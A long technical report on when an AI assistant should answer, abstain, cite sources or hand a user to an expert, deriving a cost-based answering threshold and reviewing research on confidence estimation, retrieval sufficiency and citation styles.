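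Later methods are designed to answer more questions at the same risk, but they can easily lose the guarantee. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, examined one that keeps a running total over the sample. Each accepted right answer lowers the total a little, and each accepted wrong answer raises it a lot. The method then picks the loosest threshold at which the total is low enough. Since the total can rise and fall as the threshold loosens, a loose threshold may pass by chance after stricter ones have failed. Wang, Ye and colleagues constructed an exact example in which the method misses its target even though all the draws are independent. Their fix starts with a threshold that separate data show to be safe and loosens it by a limited number of steps. It sometimes has little room to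 loosen the threshold, and it controls the error rate averaged over possible calibration samples, a weaker guarantee than Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

### Adding the other responses

Chow's rule applies the same penalty, d, whenever a system declines to answer, whatever happens next. But an assistant that doesn't answer can usually still help by pointing to sources or handing the user on, and how sure it must be before answering depends on how useful that help would be. The extension of Chow's rule below accounts for this. It is this report's own illustration, not a published result.

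Let a reply that leaves the user neither better nor worse off count as 0. Then let b be the benefit of a right answer, c the harm of a wrong one, s the value of being shown sources and h the value of a hand-off. With probability p of being right, an answer is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. The system should answer when this is more than the better alternative offers:

pb − (1 − p)c > max(s, h)

The left side equals p(b + c) − c. Adding c to both sides and dividing by b + c gives the threshold:

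p > (max(s, h) + c) / (b + c)

When its confidence is below the threshold for answering, the system shows sources (worth s) or hands the user on (worth h), whichever is worth more. If both would leave the user worse off than no help at all, the best response is "I don't know", and 0 replaces max(s, h).

For example, a user might ask when a museum closes. A right answer is worth 1, which only sets the scale. Pointing to the museum's own page is worth 0.4, because the user still has to find the hours on it, and a hand-off is worth less than that. A wrong closing time does about as much harm as a right one does good, so c, the harm from a wrong answer, is 1. The threshold is (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 0.70, so the system should answer if it is at least 70% sure.

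The tenant wants to know how long a landlord may keep the deposit. The source is again worth 0.4, but a tenant who relies on a wrong deadline may lose money, so let c be 4. The threshold rises to (0.4 + 4)/(1 + 4), or 0.88. If a tenants' advice line can take the question and that hand-off is worth 0.7, the threshold rises to (0.7 + 4)/(1 + 4), or 0.94.

| Request | Harm of an error (c) | Best alternative | Threshold | Tolerable chance of error |
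|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum hours | 1 | Sources, 0.4 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Tenant's deposit | 4 | Sources, 0.4 | 0.88 | 12% |
| Tenant's deposit, advice line open | 4 | Hand-off, 0.7 | 0.94 | 6% |

At 80% confidence, the assistant should tell the museum visitor the closing time, because answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average and showing the page is worth only 0.4. At the same confidence, it should show the tenant the law instead of answering. A right answer there has a benefit of 1 but a wrong one has a harm of 4, so answering is worth 0.8 − (0.2 × 4) = 0 on average.

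The last column gives the highest chance of error the assistant can tolerate, (b − max(s, h))/(b + c). The numerator is how much more a right answer is worth than the best alternative. The advice line cuts this difference from 0.6 to 0.3, which halves the tolerable chance of error. With a good alternative available, the assistant must therefore be surer before it answers, even if its answer is no less reliable.

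Chow's rule is the special case in which a right answer is worth 0, a wrong one does harm of 1 and the only alternative is worth −d. The formula then gives (−d + 1)/(0 + 1), which is 1 − d.

The formula also covers requests that no answer can satisfy. Someone who types "Pandora" to hear music gets little value from a correct description of the service, say 0.2, but the full value of 1 from the link. With c at 0.5, the threshold is 1.5/0.7, or about 2.1. A probability can't exceed 1, so the assistant should hand the user on, however sure it is of its description. The user's intent affects b, s and h, while the assistant's reliability affects p.

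### When the alternative can also be wrong

So far h has been a fixed number, but the person who takes over a request may also make a mistake, and learning to defer takes this into account. In ordinary training with a reject option, the model incurs the same penalty every time it passes on an input. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replace this penalty with the other party's loss on that input. They prove that the fixed penalty is the special case in which the other party does equally well on every input.

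One example is a model that screens for melanoma and is poor at detecting the unpigmented kind. If the penalty for passing on a case is fixed, the model should pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should classify them itself, even though its confidence is low. It should also pass on a case where its confidence is fairly high if the doctor is more accurate still.

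Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. A neural network with extra information stood in for the judge. To make this judge inconsistent, they flipped its predictions 30% of the time for defendants below the average age, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The best combinations of model and judge still did better than either alone. The model passed the judge more of the older defendants, for whom the judge was reliable, and fewer of the younger ones. At every rate of passing, it beat a model trained with a fixed penalty. Simulated judges make more regular mistakes than real ones, so the size of the gain may differ with real judges, but it should still come from passing them the cases they judge reliably.

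Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that in the simplest case, where only errors count, a system should pass an input on when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best prediction. A model that is 60% sure should answer if the expert would be right half the time, and one that is 90% sure should pass the input on if the expert would be right 97% of the time.

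Mozannar and Sontag show that training the model alone and comparing it with a separate estimate of the expert's accuracy can go wrong when the model is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the expert handles one large group of cases perfectly. A model trained alone has to fit both that group and a smaller one, and it fits neither. If it is trained together with the rule for passing cases on, it can leave the large group to the expert and learn the small one well.

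The same idea gives a way to estimate h. Let q be the probability that the adviser gets this request right, and let k be the cost to the user of waiting and explaining. Then h = qb − (1 − q)c − k, and if the hand-off is the best alternative, the threshold simplifies to:

p > q − k/(b + c)

The assistant should answer even if it is slightly less reliable than the adviser, because the user doesn't have to wait. This allowance for waiting shrinks as the harm of an error grows. In the tenant's case, if the adviser is right 98% of the time and waiting reduces the value of the referral by 0.2, then h = 0.98 − 0.08 − 0.2 = 0.7, the value used above, and the threshold is 0.98 − 0.04 = 0.94. If the adviser is right only 90% of the time, h drops to 0.3. Pointing the tenant to the statute is then worth more than having them call the adviser, and the threshold returns to 0.88.

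A system can also repeat this comparison while it writes an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate after each word fragment how likely the answer is to end up right, and stop it when the estimate falls below the value of the fallback, such as a person or a stronger model. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When it abandoned 90% of its attempts under this rule, 64% of the rest were right, against 34% for the best of the other methods tested. The rule gives a wrong answer a value of 0, the same as no answer, so its threshold is the value of the fallback. That suits calculations where a program will catch a wrong answer, but in the tenant's case the system would answer at 71% confidence even with the advice line open.

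When an assistant takes actions, the timing of a handover also matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that handing over is most valuable before the system commits to an action and may lose value as side effects accumulate. For example, a travel agent can help a customer more before the customer has paid for the wrong flight.

### Difficulties with the rule

The numbers b, c, s and h are less reliable than they look. Geifman and El-Yaniv avoid such numbers altogether, and ask the reader to imagine setting them for an autopilot that may disengage itself. Franc and colleagues note that the harm from an error and the harm from declining to answer may not be measurable in the same units. For example, a wrong answer about a drug can harm the user's health, while a link takes up half a minute of their time.

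An operator can instead fix a maximum error rate and answer as many questions as possible within it, or fix the share of questions to be answered and make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that, if the true probabilities are known, both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a cut-off on the expected loss. An operator who sets a 2% limit is therefore still deciding, without stating it, how serious an error is compared with not answering. A single limit also treats errors about films and errors about medicines as equally serious, as the earlier example showed.

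It seems better to state how much harm a wrong answer does, and the figure needn't be exact. Multiplying all four values by ten doesn't change the decision, so an operator only has to judge ratios, such as whether a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good. If pointing to sources is worth 0.4, raising c from 10 to 20 moves the threshold only from about 0.95 to 0.97, so a few rough classes of harm may be enough. The hard part is then getting a confidence score accurate enough to distinguish 95% from 97%, and the bounds above suggest how many labelled examples that takes. An operator that earns more when users stay on the page also has a reason to set s and h too low.

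These values differ from one user to the next. A lawyer can read the statute in a minute, while a tenant with poor English may get nothing from it. In *LHAW* (2026), researchers told an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was sitting with it waiting for questions, was working nearby but available, or was a busy executive it should hardly ever disturb. The less available the user was said to be, the more the agent gained from each question it asked. So a model can take account of how disruptive a question would be, at least when told in crude terms. Most users don't say, so the assistant has to guess.

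The value of sources also rises and falls with p. If the search found only irrelevant pages, the assistant's answer is more likely to be wrong and the pages are less useful to the user. A system that falls back on links whenever its confidence is low will therefore often show bad ones. It needs to estimate s for each request, just as a system that learns to defer must estimate the expert's accuracy.

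Long answers cause a different problem, because p only makes sense if an answer is either right or wrong. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles this for image captions by measuring how similar a caption is to a reference caption and using a cut-off to label it right or wrong. For a paragraph of advice, a single label like this hides which claims are reliable. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each 98% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only 82%. That is below the tenant's threshold of 0.88, so the assistant should withhold the whole answer, even though the tenant may need only the claim about the deadline.

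It makes more sense to apply the rule separately to each claim the user is likely to act on, weighing the benefit and harm of each. The assistant can then state the claims that pass and quote the source for the rest. Deleting the doubtful claims instead can leave an answer vague or uninformative, as Wang, Duan and colleagues note of two earlier methods. For example, a reply that gives the general principle of tenancy law but omits the deadline is no use to the tenant.

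Finally, the threshold is lower if some users notice mistakes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes the related point that an assistant may do best to act on an ambiguous request at once if the user can easily correct it afterwards. Suppose that half of the tenants who get a wrong answer spot the error and turn to the statute, which is worth 0.3 to them by then. The average harm of a wrong answer falls from 4 to 1.85, and the threshold from 0.88 to 0.79. Citations beside the text could help users spot errors. But people often ask because they don't know the subject, which makes a plausible error hard for them to spot. Users who check every answer against its source gain little from the answer, which lowers b and raises the threshold again.

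## How can a system tell whether its answer is likely to be right?

The threshold for answering is useful only if the system can estimate p, the probability that its answer is right. A language model doesn't output p, so the system has to infer it from the model's behavior or from the retrieved pages.

An estimate should at least rank right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. Comparing a score with a fixed threshold also requires *calibration*, which means, for example, that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right.

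Calibration alone does not make a confidence score useful. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right half the time. If every answer gets a score of 0.5, the scores are perfectly calibrated but useless. Scores of 0.75 for every right answer and 0.25 for every wrong one are badly calibrated, but they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. An operator with some marked answers can discover that 0.75 means "right" and rescale the scores, but rescaling cannot help when every answer has the same score.

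### The probability of the words

A language model writes one token (word fragment) at a time and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This takes almost no extra computation, but the system needs access to the probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. Two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.35. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities removes this effect, but it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a ten-token sentence contains nine routine tokens at 0.99 and a year at 0.4. The average is about 0.90 per token, even though the year is quite uncertain.

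Both versions also depend on how an answer is worded, not only on what it claims. A model may give nearly all its probability to answers that name Paris as the French capital, but split it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", so that each wording gets a low probability.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the wording problem by comparing meanings. Their method asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A language model then groups the answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In the simple form that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, p_k is the share of answers in group k:

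H = −Σ p_k log p_k

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D. If seven of ten sampled answers are G12C and three are G12D, the entropy H is 0.61 (with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the wording alone. But the method can group answers badly. When some samples dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, it counted these as two meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

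For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. They generated questions that each claim would answer, then sampled three new answers to each question. This method worked better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true. It suits a policy that judges each claim separately, but checking a paragraph of advice may require dozens of extra answers.

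Sampling can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the training data repeat a misconception, all ten samples may repeat it too, and the entropy would then be 0. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines agreement among samples with token probabilities, since each can catch errors that the other misses. Errors that the model makes consistently and with confidence remain hard to detect.

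### Asking the model to check its answer

A system can also ask the model whether its own answer is correct. It can ask for a percentage confidence, or it can ask for "True" or "False" and use the probability the model assigns to "True", which requires one short extra pass.

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested the True-or-False version on five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the highest average log-probability, then judged its own choice. The questions included hard school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions.

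On ARC-Challenge, scoring Qwen-7B's answers by average log-probability gave an AUROC of 0.555, and the check raised it to 0.886. At a 10% error rate, the model could then answer 46% of the questions instead of under 1%. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667. TinyLlama's fell from 0.562 to 0.363, which is worse than chance, so TinyLlama tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. For Qwen-1.5B, rewording the check changed the result from 0.548 to 0.620.

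The average log-probability is also a weak baseline. Summing the log-probabilities instead, with no second pass, gave Qwen-7B an AUROC of 0.753 on ARC-Challenge and 0.742 on TruthfulQA, where it beat the check. The comparison isn't quite even, because summing also changes which answers are selected, possibly for the better. Still, an operator should try the summed score before adding a check.

Phalod suggests that a model may detect a slip in its reasoning but fail to detect that a fluent answer is false. This would fit the results for repeated samples, since a model that has learned a misconception will probably also rate it as correct. The two sets of questions differ in other ways too, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

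### Reading the model's internal activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict whether an answer is right. To build one, researchers collect many answers, mark each as right or wrong, average the activations over each answer's tokens and fit the classifier. The probe adds almost no computation to each request, but it needs marked answers and access to the model's internals. A company that rents a model through an interface usually has no such access.

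Subramani and colleagues tested probes on six models. They scored each method on how well it decided whether to trust an answer, from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, the model's raw probability scored 0.72 and a probe on a late layer scored 0.83. The gain was largest for high-risk decisions, where the threshold is at least two-thirds. There the raw probability scored 0.54 and the probe 0.80. For summaries of scientific papers, both methods scored 0.92 on high-risk decisions.

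A probe may have learned patterns that hold only for its training questions. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a similar classifier performed worse when it was trained on one dataset and tested on another. An operator that trains a probe on trivia therefore has little reason to trust it on tenancy law.

### How the signals compare

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 17 datasets, using the same answers for every method. The table gives the AUROC on question answering for two of its models.

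| Signal | Extra cost | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | A few words | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Probability of the words | None | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Model's check of its own answer | One short pass | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether samples support the answer | Five more answers | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | Five more answers | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe (a method called SAPLMA) | Marked answers and access to activations | 0.81 | 0.74 |

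The best probes did well on most tasks, but others were close to useless, and no family of methods was best in every test. Stated confidence was generally a weak guide to whether an answer was right. Semantic entropy did much worse than in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten and included multiple-choice questions, which the method was not designed for. The four models in the main comparison had at most 14 billion parameters, and the ranking may differ for the largest current models, so an operator has to test the methods on its own model and users' questions.

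### Training the model to abstain

Developers can also train the model itself to say "I don't know". One recent method, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Such training usually leads to fewer wrong answers, but this may be only because the model answers fewer questions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, therefore compared methods at matched coverage. They measured the share of questions that a trained model answered, then set the threshold on the original model's confidence so that it answered the same share. At coverage c, they split the error rate among the answers into parts:

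error rate = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions. A is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of answers given. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. A method withholds answers to 300 questions, including 240 that the model would have got wrong, so D is 0.8. The remaining 700 answers contain 60 errors, or 8.6%. If training also corrects 35 of those errors, the rate falls to 3.6%, although the model's decisions about when to abstain are no better.

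Zhang and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. TruthRL's D averaged 84.3%, compared with 59.5% for a threshold on the average log-probability and 84.6% for one on semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage, about five percentage points, came from answering better.

They then trained the models only to give right answers and put a threshold on a probe afterwards. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this combination had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The gain came from one model, Qwen3-8B, where the difference was five points. On the other two models, the combination was 0.3 points worse on average. The two approaches are about equally accurate, but the operator can change a separate threshold at any time.

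If a response policy requires 70% confidence for questions about museum hours and 88% for questions about a tenant's deposit, one model with a separate confidence score can serve both. By contrast, retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. Training for accuracy also often weakened the model's own confidence signals, most clearly for Llama, so an operator should refit the probe after each round of training.

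### Does an average guarantee hold for each kind of question?

A threshold that keeps the average error rate below a limit can still allow many errors on one kind of question, as with the films and medicines above. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the error-prone kind becomes more common. They set a single threshold for a 10% error limit using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions from ARC-Challenge, then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard.

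Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded it in any trial. For Gemma-3-4B, whose confidence scores ranked answers poorly, separate thresholds reduced the rate only from 15% to 11%.

Salem and colleagues had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, and that definition might itself have caused the failure. When they repeated the test using another model's confidence to define difficulty, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

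If each group has its own threshold, an operator needs at least 29 accepted answers from a group, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that the group's error rate is below 10%. For the guarantee to hold for five groups at once, the operator can divide the 5% chance of failure equally among them, and each group then needs at least 44 accepted answers, all correct.

Salem and colleagues' full method makes this correction. It applies the most specific group's threshold first, then a broader group's if the answer fails. With it, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on the ordinary mix of questions, but they answered much less often. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85% with a single threshold to 48%, and Llama's from 70% to 48%.

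ARC-Challenge covers only science, so these results don't show whether the method could treat questions about medicines separately instead of averaging them with questions about films. On a harder test with many subjects, the models almost always abstained. The thresholds also depend on the prompt. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its error rate rose to 20%. A new threshold brought it down to 7%, but the model then answered only 36% of questions instead of 67%.

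### Do the retrieved pages contain the answer?

A search-connected assistant can also examine its evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of pages as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from them. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, told to apply this definition and given one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

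Giving a model pages to read can make it too willing to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without pages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%. These are 2024 models, but *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) found the same weakness in 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models were told to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, but they still answered between 40% and 99% of such questions. Some also refused many questions that the documents did answer.

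A separate check before the model writes anything could prevent this. Chen and colleagues use the example of asking when the director of *Parasite* was born. A passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and another about the film's award are both relevant, but neither gives his date of birth. Their program, RINSE, checks whether the passages cover every part of the question and whether any of them gives an answer. A small language model also reads them together, because the answer may depend on more than one.

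RINSE ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading commercial model asked directly. It took 36.5 milliseconds per question. Its accuracy fell to 68% on its worst dataset, so it is useful as a filter but not reliable enough to use alone.

Abstaining whenever the pages are insufficient would also lose many right answers. The models Joren and colleagues tested were still right 35% to 62% of the time, because they supplied the missing fact themselves, made a correct inference or guessed well. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to predict errors. For the same share of questions answered, this raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points for one model on one dataset but added nothing for the same model on another.

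The definition also counts contradictory pages as insufficient, although an assistant should handle them differently from missing evidence. If no page gives the deposit deadline, the assistant can search again. If two pages give different deadlines, it can look for the statute or show the user both. Some pages only seem to conflict because the question is ambiguous, like the one about the singer on "Gimme Shelter", and the assistant can then give both answers.

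Pages with enough information to answer a question can still be wrong or out of date. A page with last year's museum hours will pass a check for sufficiency. The assistant also has to compare the page's age with how quickly the fact changes. An old page about Roman water clocks is probably fine, but opening hours from last winter may not be. The date on a page is weak evidence, because a site can update the page without checking the hours.

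### Deciding whether to search

Searching takes time, so an assistant shouldn't do it for every request. If b is again the benefit of a right answer and c the harm of a wrong one, a search that raises the chance of being right from p₀ to p₁ adds (p₁ − p₀)(b + c) to the value of the answer. With the earlier figures, raising the chance from 90% to 95% adds 0.10 for the question about the museum's hours and 0.25 for the one about the tenant's deposit. If the wait lowers the value by 0.15, the assistant should search only for the deposit question.

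To estimate p₀, the system can draft an answer and apply one of the signals above. Farquhar and colleagues suggest searching when semantic entropy is high, but drawing ten samples may take longer than the search. The model would use less computation if it judged the question before answering.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger model. They had each model try a problem five times to see whether it could solve it, then trained it to predict the result. Models trained on these results alone kept, on average, only about a third of their ability in mathematics and a fifth in science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct predictions, left their ability intact.

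After this training, Qwen3-4B scored 0.80 in mathematics on a measure that weighs both decisions equally, where 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy, calculated from five full answers, scored 0.75, and the best untrained method that used only the question scored 0.57. The same training could probably teach a model when to search, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

Such a model would still miss facts that changed after its training. If a museum has since changed its hours, the model may give the old ones in every sample, with high confidence. Fixed rules, such as Anthropic's instruction to search for current prices and recent events, therefore remain useful even with a good confidence score. After each search, a sufficiency check can help the assistant decide whether to search again.

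### Correctness and usefulness

These signals estimate only whether an answer is correct, which usually means whether it matches a reference answer. Suppose all ten sampled answers give KRAS G12C as the target of sotorasib, and a clear, recent page confirms it. The confidence score is equally high for a student revising for an exam, who needs only the answer, and for a doctor writing a review article, who also needs a paper to cite.

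## When does a correct answer still serve the user worse than its source?

The doctor who needs to cite a paper on sotorasib gets more from being shown one (s) than from the right answer (b). This puts the threshold for answering above 1, as it was for the "Pandora" request, so the assistant should show the paper.

The same can happen to the tenant. Suppose the landlord has already refused to return the deposit and the tenant has to write back. A correct but unsupported deadline may now be worth only 0.6, and the paragraph of the statute 0.7. With c, the harm of a wrong answer, still at 4, the threshold rises from 0.88 to 4.7/4.6, or about 1.02. The law and the assistant are unchanged, so the rise comes entirely from the tenant's need to write a reply.

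### The case against direct answers

Two papers made the general argument before ChatGPT existed. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (Potthast, Hagen and Stein, 2020) describes how search engines went from listing sources that match a query to recommending a single source, and then to extracting an answer from it. Users seem to like this because it is quick and convenient, but they run a higher risk of error and consider fewer possibilities before they decide. A list lets the user see that there is a second result, while a voice assistant that reads out one answer usually gives no hint that others exist. Potthast and colleagues call this a dilemma because the convenience is real, but they argue that the drawbacks are greater than people expect.

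*Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) argues that people search to explore, compare and learn, often before they know what to ask for, and that a finished answer cuts this short. The paper was responding to plans Google made public in 2021 for language models that would answer questions as an expert does, but this objection applies however good the model is. The paper also argues that a language model only manipulates the form of language, and that when it gets arithmetic right it has merely put together suitable strings from its training data. That argument is much less convincing now that models handle arithmetic and long chains of reasoning well.

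In one example, someone types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organisations. An answer that recommends one of the charities could be correct and still leave the user unaware that the city runs its own scheme. In another example, someone asks for the best mattress without knowing what a mattress should cost or which features to compare. They could learn both by browsing a shop's list.

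Shah and Bender offer no experiments, and they accept that a direct answer can suit a simple lookup. They saw no sign that users had asked for such a system, but AI Mode has since proved very popular. They also thought that a program would need "science-fiction level advances" to do what a librarian does with a vague question, but a current assistant can ask which city the user lives in and how soon the hearing is, though models seldom ask unless told to. A list of links offers little protection either, since it includes the predatory organisations. An assistant that laid out the kinds of help available, with links, and warned about the predators would probably do better than a bare list or a single recommendation.

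### Conditions, wording and time

Shah and Bender give the example of a user in the United States who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse. Which nurse a person can call depends on their hospital or insurance plan. Many web pages tell "you" to call at any hour and don't need to explain who "you" are, because the organisation's name is at the top of the page. An assistant can copy the number accurately but leave out that it is only for that organisation's patients or members. With a list of results, the user at least sees several organisations' names and may realise that the choice matters.

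A missing condition is harder to catch when it appears elsewhere on the page and not in the passage the assistant used. The assistant can add the condition ("for members of this plan") or ask which plan the user has. If it does neither, the user is better off with the page. Medical reference values carry the same risk. For example, Google's summaries of normal liver-test results made no allowance for the patient's age or sex.

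Sometimes a summary drops a condition that the source passage includes. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had GPT-4 condense some quotations about diabetes. The source says patients have a certain blood test "at least twice a year, or as often as he [the doctor] recommends", but the condensed version kept only "at least twice a year". This omission would do little harm, since "at least" allows for more tests. A similar omission would be more harmful if a medicine's label allowed one tablet every six hours and no more than three a day, because someone who read only the first half might take four.

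Even a fair paraphrase of a contract or statute can fail the user. An insurance policy may cover theft "following forcible entry". "Your policy covers burglary" is a good enough summary for most purposes, but a customer who left a window open needs the exact wording, because a theft through that window may not be covered. The customer may also have to quote the policy to the insurer, which isn't bound by an assistant's summary.

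People seem to want original sources when a lot is at stake. Worledge and colleagues surveyed 200 people, spread evenly over four generations. Those who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions and chatbots for lower-stakes research. The survey asked about chatbots that gave no citations, so the preference may be weaker with current assistants. It also measured only preferences, which don't show that people come to less harm when they use search engines.

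A correct answer can also go out of date before the user acts on it. If someone asks at noon whether the 18:10 train is running, the assistant's reply will be six hours old by 18:00, while the operator's live page should still be right. For road closures during a flood, c is large as well. This argument hardly needs an experiment, and existing tests of source quality are too coarse to provide one. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives full marks for freshness to a page updated within the past year.

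### Five ways to use a source

An assistant can respond with something between free prose and a bare list of sources. Worledge and colleagues define five ways of responding, each giving the system more freedom with its sources than the one before.

| Way of responding | What the system may do | Rated usefulness | Time to check a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | List passages from the sources | Lowest | Little to check: the text is the source |
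| Quoted | Join short quotations with a few words of its own | Clearly higher | The baseline |
| Paraphrased | Reword the quotations, adding and removing nothing | Slightly higher again | Over 40% longer than quoted |
| Entailed | Also leave things out and draw conclusions that follow | Clearly higher again | Longer than paraphrased |
| Abstractive | Also add claims that the cited sources don't support | Highest | Up to three times as long as quoted |

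To make the comparison fair, they built all five from the same passages. GPT-4 wrote a reply that consisted mostly of quotations, then rewrote it in each of the freer styles. They also tested Google's Gemini, and GPT-4 answering from its own knowledge with citations added afterwards. Thirty-one paid online workers judged replies to 480 questions. Some were real Google searches, some were searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, some were medical questions, and the rest could be answered only by combining facts from several passages.

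One of the questions asks whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The quoted reply gives four sentences about the films and directors, including a date of birth, and leaves the user to work out the answer. The entailed reply starts with "No" and identifies one director as Argentine and the other as British. For questions like this, and for the medical ones, paraphrasing the sources did not improve ratings over quoting them. Ratings rose only when the system could omit details and draw a conclusion.

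Worledge and colleagues report that usefulness rose by over 200% from the extractive replies to GPT-4's free answers. Workers rated usefulness from 1 to 3, and a score on that scale can rise by at most 200%, so the scores must have been rescaled in some way. The order of the five styles is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

Citations got worse as the writing got freer. In replies built from quotations, at least 95% of citations supported something in their sentence, but a sentence with a relevant citation can still contain a claim that no source supports. When GPT-4 answered freely and citations were added afterwards, the sources fully supported only 43% of sentences. For Gemini, the figure was 15%. Those replies were also slow to check. GPT-4's free answers had about three citations per cited sentence, which explains part of the delay, but Gemini's had only one and its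 sentences still took longer to check than those in any style built from quotations.

The systems date from 2024, and newer ones may cite better. The workers judged whether a reply seemed useful, but often couldn't tell whether it was true. The extractive replies were lists of passages about 1,000 characters long, separated from the rest of their pages, so their low score doesn't measure how useful it is to read the statute itself. None of the measures detects omissions, so a sentence that leaves out an exception could pass all of them.

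Even the entailed style, which should add nothing, can change the meaning. In one of the printed examples, the original sentence is about the Episcopal Church's emphasis on "shared authority". In the version for a third-grader, the church's members "make sure everyone agrees", which shared authority does not require.

Worledge and colleagues recommend extractive or quoted replies for work such as a lawyer's search through legal documents, and freer writing where people have less need to check. One reply can also combine both styles. The tenant could get the deadline in a plain sentence, with the paragraph of the statute quoted underneath to send to the landlord.

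### Do people follow the link?

A quick check helps only if the user makes it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew at full price and applied for the reduced rate, but the airline refused.

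In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument because Air Canada had not explained why the policy page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

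This case involves a wrong answer rather than a correct one that served the user badly, but it weakens the common defence that a link beside a synthesized answer makes up for the answer's faults. Moffatt had the link but no reason to think he needed it. The airline's own policy page was clear, so the chatbot could have quoted only the sentence about completed travel.

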